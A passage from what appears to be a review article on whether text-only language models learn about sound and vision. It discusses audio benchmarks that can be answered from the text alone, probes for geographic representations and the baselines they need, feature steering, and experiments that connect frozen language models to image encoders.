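| OLMo-3 7B | 69.1% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 44.9% |
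| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1% | 53.6% | 56.4% | 47.7% |

The models that did better on text generally did better on audio. The correlation is between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on which text and audio scores one compares. Lu and colleagues conclude that a written test that takes few resources to run can be a reliable guide to which language model to connect.

### Whether text scores predict hearing

If that conclusion holds, an evaluator could estimate how well a model would understand audio before anyone built a version that accepts it. But with only eight models, the correlations are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.71, and from about 0.3 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.82. Four of the eight are also Qwen models, so the pattern may partly reflect something else that Qwen models have in common.

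In the table, a higher text score didn't always come with a higher audio score. Phi-4 14B beat Phi-4-mini by 16 points on AKB-2000, but with audio they were level on MMAU. Qwen2.5 7B came first on MMAU but sixth on MMAR, and the correlation between these two audio tests was only 0.40. It therefore isn't clear that they measure a single "hearing" ability that a text score could predict.

The correlation between scores from descriptions and scores from audio also varied with the type of sound. It was 0.81 for speech but weaker for music and other sounds, especially on MMAR. Lu and colleagues think the connector was the bottleneck because it had too little music and too few other sounds to learn from. That is plausible, and it means that a text score can't predict much unless later training is good enough to make use of the model's knowledge.

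A bigger problem is that models can answer many of the audio questions without any audio. The caption experiments hint at this. When Lu and colleagues replaced Gemini's descriptions with Whisper's transcripts of the speech in each recording, Gemini still correctly answered over half of MMAU's questions on music and on other sounds, even though transcripts contain almost nothing about a drum or a passing train.

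Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, tested eight audio-trained models on MMAU with and without the recordings. The models averaged 68.6% with audio and 44.6% without it, while guessing would give 25%. They therefore kept about 45% of their advantage over guessing when the recordings were removed. On MMAR, they kept about 29%. One MMAU question asks for the source of "the moo sound", which can be answered from the text alone.

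Foo and colleagues also gave the questions, again without recordings, to the text-only models that the audio models were built from. On MMAU, Qwen2.5 7B scored 45.5%, 17 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B at 28.4%. Qwen2.5 led by only 10 points in Lu and colleagues' experiment, which included the audio. Qwen2.5's lead with audio could therefore be due entirely to better guessing from the wording. On MMAR, Qwen2.5 led by 9 points without audio and was slightly behind with it.

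*MMAU-Pro* (2025) tried to make this kind of guessing harder by giving its audio questions more wrong answers and more plausible ones. Text-only models scored between 16% and 30% without the recordings, and the paper concludes that language alone isn't enough. Foo and colleagues then tried the text-only Qwen3-30B on its multiple-choice questions and got 41.0%, compared with 25.9% for guessing. A stronger model may find clues in the wording that weaker ones missed, so evaluators need to repeat the no-audio check with every new model.

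General ability could also produce the correlation. Lu and colleagues found that models that did well on AKB-2000 did well in every category, and they take this as a sign that the scores reflect general language ability more than special exposure to writing about sound. If so, a test of history or chemistry might have predicted the audio scores just as well, but they didn't include one. The training method also complicates the result, because each language model wrote the responses that its own connector learned to reproduce, and a model that wrote better would have produced better training data.

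AKB-2000 is still a reasonable way to choose between language models before spending money on connectors, and it would have given a developer reason to avoid Llama 3.1 and OLMo-3. But it doesn't measure how well a particular model would hear. To find that out, an evaluator has to connect the model to an encoder and test the result on questions that models can't answer without listening.

### Making sounds with code

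Making a sound is a harder test than answering questions about one. In *Probing Audio-Generation Capabilities of Text-Based Language Models*, Anbazhagan, Kumar and colleagues (2025) ran a sound version of Sharma and colleagues' drawing experiment. They asked GPT-4 and the text-only Llama 3.1 70B to write Python programs that produce musical notes, environmental sounds and speech.

A digital recording is a list of numbers that trace the movement of the air. In this experiment, a four-second note took 64,000 numbers. A program can calculate them by adding waves together. For the A above middle C, it might start with a wave that repeats 440 times a second, add weaker ones at 880 and 1,320, and make the sound fade. A model would have to know how the balance between the waves and the speed of the fade help make the note sound like a piano or a flute.

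The researchers requested 1,500 notes, specifying the pitch, loudness and instrument of each and adding a short description. Llama's code produced 1,163 sound files and GPT-4's produced 919. Many of the failures came from misspelled or outdated software libraries and were unrelated to sound. The researchers measured automatically how far the notes were from real recordings, and had people listen to a sample to help interpret the distances. For six of the ten instruments, the typical note was "moderately similar", meaning it had roughly the right pitch but lacked the character of the instrument. Percussion and keyboard notes did best, and most wind instruments did poorly. Since the prompt supplied the pitch, these results are modest evidence of knowledge about sound.

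The results for environmental sounds were worse than the paper suggests. The models made 533 sounds, and for each one a network called CLAP had to pick the right label from five. CLAP matches sounds to text much as CLIP matches pictures to captions. It picked correctly 119 times, or 22%. Anbazhagan and colleagues take this as a sign of basic understanding, but random guessing would average about 107 correct labels and would reach 119 or more about one time in ten. They also report that some of the sounds CLAP mislabelled had recognisable features, and CLAP may be bad at judging synthetic noises. A proper listening test would be needed to find out.

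Neither model produced successful speech. The prompt required them to simulate the physics of the human voice, which most programmers couldn't do either.

GPT-4o, which was trained on audio, made slightly better notes for seven of the ten instruments, was no better at environmental sounds, and also failed at speech. If a model trained on audio can't write a program that produces a bark, a text-only model's failure to do so reveals little about what it has learned about barking. The experiment sets a low lower bound on all three models' knowledge of sound and no useful upper bound.

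### Writing and reading music

Musical notation is much easier for a model to work with, because the model only has to choose the notes and a synthesiser makes the sound. In *Large Language Models' Internal Perception of Symbolic Music*, Shin and Kaneko (2025) had GPT-4 write 16,250 short pieces as lists of notes, covering every combination of 13 genres and 25 styles. They trained a small network on these pieces alone to recognise genres, then tested it on real music.

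The network scored 0.453 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Networks trained on real music scored between 0.627 and 0.784, and Shin and Kaneko put chance at 0.077. So GPT-4's pieces contained a fair amount of accurate information about what distinguishes the genres, even though the format restricted every piece to eight bars, one tempo and three drum sounds. When GPT-4 read real pieces in the same format and named the genre itself, it scored only 0.150. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 could make drawings much better than it could read them. Shin and Kaneko describe GPT-4 as trained only on text, but it was probably also trained on images, perhaps including pictures of sheet music.

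Text-only models do better at reading some kinds of score. Spanio, Torabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs understand LilyPond?*, tested four of them on LilyPond, a code-like language for typesetting music. The models picked the right genre from four options 79% to 96% of the time and the right composer 50% to 89% of the time. But they counted the bars correctly in at most 3% of scores and hardly ever found deliberate errors. Some of the scores are in public collections, so the models may have recognised pieces or stock features of the notation. They also had to answer without reasoning first, and a musician would struggle to count several hundred bars that way, so the low results apply only to immediate answers.

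When the models wrote LilyPond themselves, between 49% and 79% of the scores ran without errors. Adding three simple examples to the prompt raised this to at least 97%, but the scores then looked less like the Baroque music that Spanio and colleagues had asked for. Counting only the scores that ran would show an improvement and miss this change in style.

The largest elicitation gap comes from *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, which tests whether models can write a tune that meets specified conditions. A request might specify a key, a metre, a number of bars and a final note, and a program checks each one. The text-only Llama 3.1 70B satisfied 63% of requests with one condition and 4.4% of those with four. If it had met each condition independently 63% of the time, it would have met all four in about 16% of cases, so combining conditions seems to be difficult in itself.

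The researchers then trained Qwen3 4B, a far smaller text-only model, without showing it any examples of music. They had it write tunes and rewarded it according to the program's checks, which test whether a tune follows rules, not whether people would want to hear it. After 300 rounds of updates, its success rate on requests with one to four conditions rose from 16% to about 80%, and it easily beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Some of that is new skill, since the model practised on thousands of requests. But it could only learn from tunes it could already write, so its score before training was a very poor guide to how close it was to doing the task.

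There is very little evidence of any kind about the strongest recent models. *The Goldborg Variations*, an art project, gave models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the bass line of Bach's Goldberg Variations and had them rework it repeatedly in Strudel, a language for performing music with code. If a program failed, the model got another try. The project's creator could tell Opus 4.5 from Opus 4.6 by ear in 13 of 14 cases, and enjoyed much of the music. But the project had no panel of listeners or set task, and the creator doesn't report which models had trained on audio.

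## What measurements inside models show

A text-only model that can't write a program to produce the sound of a dog's bark may still have learned a lot about barking, and a test of its outputs would miss this. Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for such knowledge more directly by recording the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

The weakest claim that recordings of a model's activity can support is that a researcher can work out a fact, such as a city's longitude, from them. A stronger claim is that the same part of the activity appears whenever a concept does, whether in prose or in drawing code. The strongest evidence comes from changing the activity and seeing the model's behaviour change, because this shows that the model uses the information.

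### Reading coordinates from place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world inside Llama 2, a family of text-only models. They gave the models almost 40,000 place names, such as "Caspian Sea" and "St. Peter's Basilica", and recorded the activity in each layer at the last token of the name. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from that activity. Unlike the land-or-water maps, this method didn't require the models to answer a question.

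A linear probe multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the activity for "London" were two numbers, (5, 0.3), and the probe had learned the weights 10 and 5 for latitude. It would predict 10 × 5 + 5 × 0.3 = 51.5 degrees north, which is correct. In Llama 2, the activity is a list of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, depending on the model's size.

To find the weights, Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which chooses the table of weights W that minimises

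‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here A holds the recorded activity, with one row per place, and Y holds the true coordinates. The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit quirks of the places it trains on, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers then tested each probe on places left out of its training and scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average location.

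| Places | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |

The scores rose with model size and were lowest for New York, where many of the places are obscure. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, so a weighted sum of the model's activations captures most of the location information that the probes can recover. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before a place's name made the probe noticeably less accurate.

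In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) trained probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is also text-only, to predict each landmark's position on a globe. The probes used three coordinates instead of two because a flat map puts neighbours such as Fiji and Samoa at opposite edges. On landmarks left out of training, the average error was 535 miles, measured in a straight line through the Earth. But jacob_drori had first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 landmarks because the model couldn't identify their country, so the figure covers only places the model had already learned something about.

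### What the probe may be adding

Suppose Llama 2 has one internal signal for "in France" and another for "in Japan", but no information about where either country is. A probe could still learn to turn the first signal into the latitude and longitude of central France. It would place every French town there and score fairly well, but it would have learned that location from the coordinates in its own training data rather than from Llama 2.

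Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection and tested it by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured error as the share of other places whose predictions landed nearer to a town's true location than the town's own prediction did, so chance is 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the town's country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. The researchers call this weak evidence that the model represents space, since it might have signals for larger regions as well as for countries. Within New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, so there is little sign of a city map that extends beyond the boroughs used to train the probe.

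The objection applies even more strongly to the globe. jacob_drori kept only landmarks whose country the model could name, and the test set came from the same countries as the training set. A probe that put each landmark in the middle of its country could have achieved much of the reported accuracy.

A reader of the post suspected that much simpler models would give a similar result, because the names of nearby places tend to occur together in text. A similar result has been found for sounds. In *What Do Language Models Hear?*, Ngo and Kim (2024) trained a probe to match recordings to text-only models' representations of phrases such as "the sound of harmonica". They trained it on 70 kinds of sound and tested it on 30 others. For each recording, the probe chose from 144 labels and succeeded if the right one was in its top three, which would happen 2% of the time by guessing. With GPT-2 XL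 and one of the audio models, it succeeded on 55% of fireworks recordings and 23% of harmonica recordings.

However, Ngo and Kim also tried word2vec and GloVe, two old methods that give each word a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. These also did well, sometimes beating much more sophisticated models. Neither can answer questions, so a successful probe doesn't imply a usable ability.

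Any probe result therefore needs a baseline. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe on a navigation model could predict the position of street intersections in Manhattan with an R² of 0.988. On an untrained copy of the network with random weights, the probe still scored 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. Without this baseline, an evaluator who found an R² of 0.5 might wrongly conclude that the model had learned a map. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which labels. Researchers check for this by assigning the words random labels and testing whether the probe learns those just as well.

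### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Even a probe that adds nothing of its own may read information that the model never uses. For example, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied a network that processes strings of brackets, such as "( [ ] (", and has to track which bracket needs closing next. Probes could read from the network's activity how deeply nested the current position was, how far apart brackets were in the nested structure, and which open bracket was the most recent. Deleting the depth and distance information had almost no effect on the network's performance, but cutting off its access to the most recent open bracket made performance collapse.

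The same happens in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activity of Gemma 2 9B, a text-only model. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

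Probes can also miss information that a model uses. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some parts of the models' activity between images changed the count, although probes could recover little about the count from those parts.

For this reason, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons that behaved like the probes. One neuron in Llama 2 7B tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model unfinished sentences about famous works, ending in "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron at a range of values. Changing the neuron's value could change the decade the model predicted for all three works they tried. This is good evidence that the model uses its information about dates, and makes it more plausible that the model uses its information about places.

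### An eye in prose and an eye in code

Tarng and colleagues looked for activity inside a model that appears with the same concept in different formats. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Claude Haiku 3.5, they found a feature that was active on written descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the @ signs used as eyes in a face made of typed characters, and on the circles used as eyes in an SVG smiley. They had removed every comment and label that might have identified the drawings.

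The feature's activity depended on context. It activated on an @ below a line of forehead and between two slashes, but not on an @ by itself. In the SVG, a small circle activated it only after a larger circle had established a face. Moving the eyes above the rest of the face eliminated the activity. The feature therefore probably doesn't just detect small black circles.

The model also made mistakes that a person might make. In a drawing of a dog, a feature for mouths was most active on the curved lines of the muzzle. When the researchers moved those lines away from the eyes in the code, the feature became active on the dog's red collar instead, which looks a bit like a mouth. But the order of the code also mattered, which it wouldn't for a person looking at the picture. In a human-drawn dog, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature was active until the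 researchers swapped them.

### Turning a smile into a frown

A feature that is active on smiles might play no part in drawing them. To test this, Tarng and colleagues gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for the yellow smiley and asked for a similar picture. With its features unchanged, the model drew another smiley. The researchers then strengthened or weakened single features while the model wrote, which is called steering.

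Pushing a "say smile" feature well below its normal level made the model draw a frown, and pushing it half as far produced a straight mouth. Strengthening a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and strengthening a feature for wrinkles added wrinkles. The researchers had found these features using ordinary sentences about smiles and cats, so the same features affected both words and shapes. Features that make the model more likely to produce a word worked better than features that only respond to one, which suggests that recognising and drawing rely on partly different mechanisms. This is consistent with GPT-4's ability to draw scenes that it could barely recognise from code.

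Tarng and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They show selected examples and don't report how many features they tried or how often steering failed. They also don't discuss the models' training data, which could explain the eye feature. In 2024, Anthropic found features in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that responded to the same concept in text and in images. The newer Claude models probably trained on images too, so the eye feature could have come from photographs of faces. Even in a text-only model, it might come from typed drawings, which *ASCIIBench* (2025) notes are part of such models' pre-training data.

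Some evidence comes from models without image training. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B, a text-only model, on sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Probes could read the spatial relation from the model's activity almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence when the sentence contains the word "above". In a better test, the researchers steered the model by adding a direction for a different relation to its activity, then checked whether its output named that relation. They conclude that the model uses these directions when it makes predictions. But the test required only the right word, so steering may have made "left" or "below" more likely without changing any internal representation of the scene.

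*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons* takes up a different experiment, by Schwettmann and colleagues in 2023, on a transformer pre-trained only on text.

A 2025 paper reports that a frozen transformer connected to an image encoder had neurons in its deeper layers that responded to particular visual concepts and affected the captions it wrote. The transformer's own weights had never been trained on images, so those neurons must have developed from text.

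### Removing the direction that separates text from images

Zhang and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence about use. They took the average representation of text and the average representation of images in a multimodal model, subtracted one from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, v, along which the two kinds of input differ. They then removed that direction from the model's activity, h, while it answered questions written entirely in text:

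h ← h − α(hᵀv)v

hᵀv measures how much of the activity lies along v, and α sets how much of that to remove. For example, if h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and α = 1, then hᵀv = 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, and the new activity is (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). This removes everything along v and leaves the rest unchanged. With α = 0.5, the result would be (1.5, 4).

Doing this at a single layer of Chameleon-7B produced the 27.6-point fall in navigation and the 5.6-point rise in logic mentioned earlier. In the navigation task, the model must decide whether a list of written moves leads back to the starting point. The logic task involves expressions such as "not (True and False)".

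Removing any part of a network's activity might do damage, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 101 random directions. None had as large an effect as v. But a random direction among 4,096 dimensions usually contains only about 1/4,096 of the activity, and removing so little might be harmless whatever the direction. The researchers therefore ran a second control on the first eight layers, scaling the removal along 20 random directions to take away as much activity as removing v did. Removing v hurt navigation 15.2 points more than logic. Removing the random directions hurt navigation slightly less than logic on average, and none produced a gap close to v's.

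The controls show that v is special, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Chameleon answered only 42% of the yes-or-no navigation questions correctly before the removal, which is already below the 50% expected from guessing, and about 14% after it. A model that had only lost its spatial ability should score about 50%, so the removal must also have changed how the model answered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the change on tasks of this kind.

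Their results for Qwen3-VL 8B, another multimodal model, don't have this problem. On the harder version of a written test about how a scene looks from another position, removing v cut accuracy from 68.7% to 26.0%, about the same as guessing among four options. The model still gave complete answers almost every time, and removing random directions changed its accuracy by at most 4 points.

The direction isn't purely spatial, however. Removing it from the 32-billion-parameter version cut accuracy at recalling the colours and materials of described objects from 100% to 29%, though in the 8-billion-parameter version accuracy fell only to 96%.

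### What the removal says about image training

Removing Chameleon's direction barely affected the text-only LLaMA-7B, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that image training introduced the dependence. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch instead of building it from LLaMA-7B, which weakens the comparison. Two networks trained separately can store the same information along different directions, so Chameleon's direction might have no meaning in LLaMA-7B even if LLaMA-7B had a similar structure along another direction.

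The Qwen models are a better comparison because Alibaba built Qwen2.5-VL by adding image training to Qwen2.5. The documentation for Qwen2.5-7B describes text-only pre-training. Removing the multimodal model's direction from Qwen2.5-7B lowered its navigation score by 18.5 points more than its logic score. A related structure therefore existed before the model trained on any images, and image training seems to have strengthened it.

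None of this shows that image training makes a model better at spatial problems in text. A model can come to depend on one method even if it could have learned to do equally well with another. Guo and colleagues compared Qwen models with and without image training and found only small differences in accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the direction in Chameleon, navigation got worse at every strength they tried.

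A model's score on a text-only test may therefore depend on whether it was trained on images. A developer that trains a text-only model on images should repeat the text tests, because the new version may solve the same problems differently and fail on different ones.

### Using internal evidence in an evaluation

Internal measurements are most useful when they differ from a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to read from the multimodal model Emu3 whether a list of moves ended ahead of the starting point or behind it. The probe was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. Emu3 answered only 12–18% of the navigation questions correctly. They conclude that the model had the information but failed to use it.

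That may overstate Emu3's ability. The probe did best at the start of the network, before the model had done much computation, so the probe may have relied on simple cues in the instructions. Knowing whether the endpoint is ahead or behind also isn't enough to answer the question, since the moves can go sideways. But Emu3 scored 41.6% on the task elsewhere in the study, and a score that far below 50% on yes-or-no questions is a sign that something other than navigation went wrong. An evaluator who saw the probe result would have good reason to try other prompts or some fine-tuning before reporting that the model can't navigate.

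The probe's 90.4% measures how well a separate program, trained on the right answers, can extract one fact. Nobody knows how to use a probe's accuracy to predict what Emu3 would score after that work, because the model would still have to find the fact, combine it with others and write an answer. Similarly, the R² of 0.91 for place doesn't measure how well Llama 2 could plan a journey.

A failed search is even harder to interpret. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them, even with a sparse autoencoder that had 34 million features. What a probe finds can also depend on the prompt. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, used probes like Gurnee and Tegmark's on multimodal models that were given photographs. When they gave Gemma 3 a photograph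 and no question, the probes did worse in later layers, and in some cases worse than always guessing the average location. When they asked the model to guess the coordinates, much less of the information disappeared. With the same request, probes on a Qwen model reached an R² of 0.88 for landmarks.

Zhang and colleagues found a direction in Chameleon-30B whose removal lowered navigation scores by 33.6 points and logic scores by 0.4. They calculated it by passing real photographs through the model's own image tokenizer. Seven earlier attempts, none of which had done this, failed to find a direction that affected navigation but not logic. They at first misread those failures as a sign that the larger model had separated spatial reasoning from the difference between text and images.

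## Training experiments that connect language models to images and sound

A probe can read a city's longitude from a model's activity, but it doesn't show how much training it would take to turn that information into a usable ability. Researchers can find out by giving a text-only model a way to take in pictures or sounds, training it, and then testing it. If the model does well after only a little training, it probably had some of the ability already.

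There are other possible explanations, though. Suppose a text-only model is joined to an image encoder and learns to name animals from a thousand labelled photographs. The encoder may already have separated hippos from elephants, leaving the language model only the names to supply. A thousand photographs may also be enough to teach the task from nothing. Four controls help to separate these possibilities:

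- **Random weights.** Researchers swap the text-trained network for an identical one with random weights. If it does as well, the text made no difference.
- **Frozen weights.** They train only small parts at the edges, so the language model itself can't learn the new modality.
- **A fixed encoder.** They keep the encoder and the image training the same and change only the text that the language model learned from.
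- **Learning curves.** They record how quickly the model improves, because an ability that is already present should need fewer examples.

### GPT-2 as an image classifier

An early experiment used the first two controls. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2, a text-only model, on CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting small photographs into ten categories. (This is a different team from the Lu and colleagues who tested audio in 2026.) They cut each photograph into 64 patches and trained a new input layer to feed these to GPT-2 in place of tokens. They also trained the output layer and a few small settings, together about 0.086% of the network, and froze the rest. They used no separate encoder, so the results can't be attributed to one.

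| Frozen network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on images | 72.5% |
| GPT-2, trained on text | 68.2% |
| Trained to remember strings of bits | 62.6% |
| Random weights | 61.7% |
| Guessing | 10% |

GPT-2 scored 68.2% and the random network scored 61.7%, so text training accounts for only 6.5 points. Looking at GPT-2's score alone would overstate how much it learned about vision from text. The random network can score this high because even random layers mix the patches together in many ways, and the trained output layer can pick out the useful combinations.

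Lu and colleagues also reported that frozen GPT-2 did about as well as networks trained entirely on the new task. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, traced this result to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The original experiment had used one rate for nearly everything. When Rothermel and colleagues chose the best rate for each network, training the whole network was clearly better:

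| Network | CIFAR-10 | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, trained on text | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully trainable, random start | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully trainable, text-trained start | 77.7% | 67.8% |

The harder version of CIFAR-10 feeds in grayscale images one pixel at a time. When every weight could be updated, earlier training on text still helped on this version, but its advantage disappeared on ordinary CIFAR-10. The benefit of text training therefore depends on the task and on how much of the network is updated.

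Even a real benefit from text training may have nothing to do with vision. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) compared a GPT-2 pretrained on text with an untrained one by training both on photographs with random labels. Knowing what objects look like doesn't help to predict random labels, yet the text-trained network fitted them far better. Text training apparently makes a network easier to train. Training on meaningless data can have a similar effect. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) used 1% of a vision network's training budget on sequences of abstract symbols, which raised its accuracy on a large photograph test by 1.7%.

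Text training can also interfere with learning from images. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) built an image encoder from the text-only Qwen3-0.6B and found that its visual representations were no stronger than those of an encoder trained from scratch. One suggested reason is that a network already good at language can predict much of a caption without relying closely on the picture. Developers still use the approach. For example, *Penguin-VL* (2026) starts its encoder from the same Qwen model.

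### Seeing and hearing "just by reading"

Verma and Pilanci (2025), in *Large Language Models Implicitly Learn to See and Hear Just By Reading*, make a stronger claim for text. They also reused GPT-2's weights, but they adjusted them with a method called LoRA, which leaves a table of weights W frozen and adds a small trainable correction:

W′ = W + αAB

A and B are two narrow tables, and α sets the strength of the correction. In the smallest GPT-2, a 768 by 768 table holds 589,824 numbers. Verma and Pilanci used a width of 8, so A and B together hold 12,288 numbers, or about 2% as many. The researchers trained these corrections along with a new input layer and a new classifier.

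| Task | Text-trained GPT-2 with LoRA | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 76.6–78.4% | 80.1%, vision network trained from scratch |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 91.6–92.4% | 95.5%, vision network fine-tuned after image training |
| Music genres (GTZAN) | 66.7–68.9% | 63.1%, audio network trained from scratch |
| Everyday sounds (FSD-50K) | 41.4–44.1% | 40.4%, audio network trained from scratch |

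The ranges run from the smallest GPT-2 tested to the largest. These scores are respectable for so few trained weights, but they don't come from text training alone. For CIFAR-10, GPT-2 also learned from 50,000 labelled photographs.

The study also lacks the most important control, a GPT-2 with random weights and the same LoRA training. Rothermel and colleagues got 77.8% on CIFAR-10 from random weights, although they trained the whole network, so a score in the high seventies doesn't require pretraining on text. The audio comparisons favor GPT-2, but they are uneven. The networks trained from scratch had about 2 million trainable weights, similar to the number trained with LoRA, while GPT-2 also had between 87 million and 1.5 billion frozen weights. Its advantage may come from its training on text or just from its size.

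One of the baselines is also mislabelled. Verma and Pilanci give 72.1% for a small frozen GPT-2, but in Lu and colleagues' paper that figure belongs to a 36-layer model, and the small one got 68.2%. With the correct baseline, the gain from LoRA is 8.4 points instead of 4.5. The extra gain comes from training on photographs, so it doesn't strengthen the case for training on text.

### A single layer between pictures and words

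Most multimodal systems use a separate encoder, which raises the question of how much the encoder contributes. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, joined several image encoders to GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters. They froze the encoders and GPT-J, and used captioned pictures to train only a linear layer between each encoder and the model. A linear layer can do little more than stretch, rotate and combine the encoder's numbers.

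| Encoder | What it had learned from | Captions naming the right animal | Questions about pictures answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures and captions | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet50 | Pictures and category labels | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | Pictures only | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet50, random weights | Nothing | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| None (blind condition) | | | 37.0% |

The language model was the same in every row, so the differences in naming animals come from the encoder and the layer trained for it. An encoder that had already learned from words was much easier to connect. But when GPT-J named the wrong animal with BEIT, its answer was on average about as closely related to the right animal as its wrong answers with the other encoders. This fits the evidence that vision and language models sort things into similar broad categories but different finer ones.

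In the last column, GPT-J answered 37.0% of the questions correctly without any picture, and the best encoder added only about 3 points. Pictures encoded by BEIT lowered the score. Like the audio-trained models on MMAU, GPT-J got most of its score without the input it was supposed to use.

The encoder becomes an even bigger problem when researchers train it for the task. In *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (2025), a frozen Llama 2 solved more visual puzzles when it received them through an encoder trained from scratch than when it read written descriptions of them. Llama 2 may already have been good at the puzzles, but the encoder may also have learned to solve part of them.

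### Changing the text and keeping the pictures

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, avoided this difficulty by giving many different language models the same image training. They ran over 100 controlled experiments, using 500,000 hours of GPU time. They also trained the language models themselves, so unlike most researchers, they knew what the models' original training data contained. It was all text, although the code and web pages may have included some drawings written as text.

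Han and colleagues began with five sizes of model, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, and trained them on between zero and 100 billion tokens of web text before any image training. The models with zero tokens serve as the random-weights control. Scores on questions about pictures generally improved with more text and larger models, but the gains varied by type of question. Reading charts and printed words depended much more on the size of the model than on the amount of text. On what Han and colleagues call vision-centric questions, which involve counting, depth and spatial relations, the largest models kept improving with more text after the smaller ones had levelled off.

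The next experiment used sixteen models of 3 billion parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, law, literature, food writing or mathematics. Every model then got the same image encoder and two further stages of training. The first stage trained a connector on a million captioned images. The second fine-tuned the system on 3.5 million instructions paired with answers, 2 million of which included images.

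The models that did best on vision-centric questions, all scoring above 42%, were trained on either reasoning-heavy text (code, mathematics and academic papers) or text full of visual description, such as writing about art and food. The model trained on general web pages did best at everyday questions about pictures and at reading charts and printed words. It was also best at recognising which objects were present, especially small ones, perhaps because web pages mention many different things.

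To find out how much of each kind of text was useful, Han and colleagues had another language model sort a pool of 300 billion tokens by content. They then varied the share of one kind at a time from 0% to 100%. Scores kept rising until reasoning text made up about 75% of the total. Text describing the visual world helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off. Of the 30 blends they tried, the one with about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description had the best average score, 32.7%.

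Those percentages are less precise than they look. The worst of the 30 blends scored 30.7%, only 2 points below the best, and several came within 0.3 points of it. Every experiment used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much scores would vary by chance.

A larger test supports the general idea but complicates the explanation. The researchers trained two models of 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One used the mixture that had worked best for language, and the other used more code, mathematics and academic text. After image training, the first scored 37.3% overall and the second 38.6%. The second model gained 2.7 points on everyday questions and 2.1 on charts and printed words, but only 0.3 on vision-centric questions, where reasoning text was expected to help. It also did slightly better on language tests, so it may have been a better model in general.

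### What comes from the encoder

The best evidence that reasoning ability carries over from text comes from changing the encoder. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more encoders, both trained only on images. On reasoning-heavy questions, scores rose with the share of reasoning text in much the same way for all three encoders, so the improvement can't be specific to one encoder. The three curves differed on questions that mainly required perception.

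Han and colleagues also removed parts of the image training. Leaving out the perception examples caused the largest losses on everyday questions, charts and printed words, while leaving out the reasoning examples caused smaller losses. They conclude that a model's visual reasoning comes mostly from text, while its perception depends more on the encoder and on later training with images.

These small models may not have been reasoning. When Han and colleagues asked for explanations, a separate language model judged 4.5% of them logically sound for the model trained on no code reasoning and 9.5% for the model trained only on code reasoning. The average explanation also grew from about 8 words to 53. Han and colleagues take this as strong support for their view, but over 90% of even the better model's explanations failed, and some of the extra length may be a style learned from code.

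### Learning to answer without the pictures

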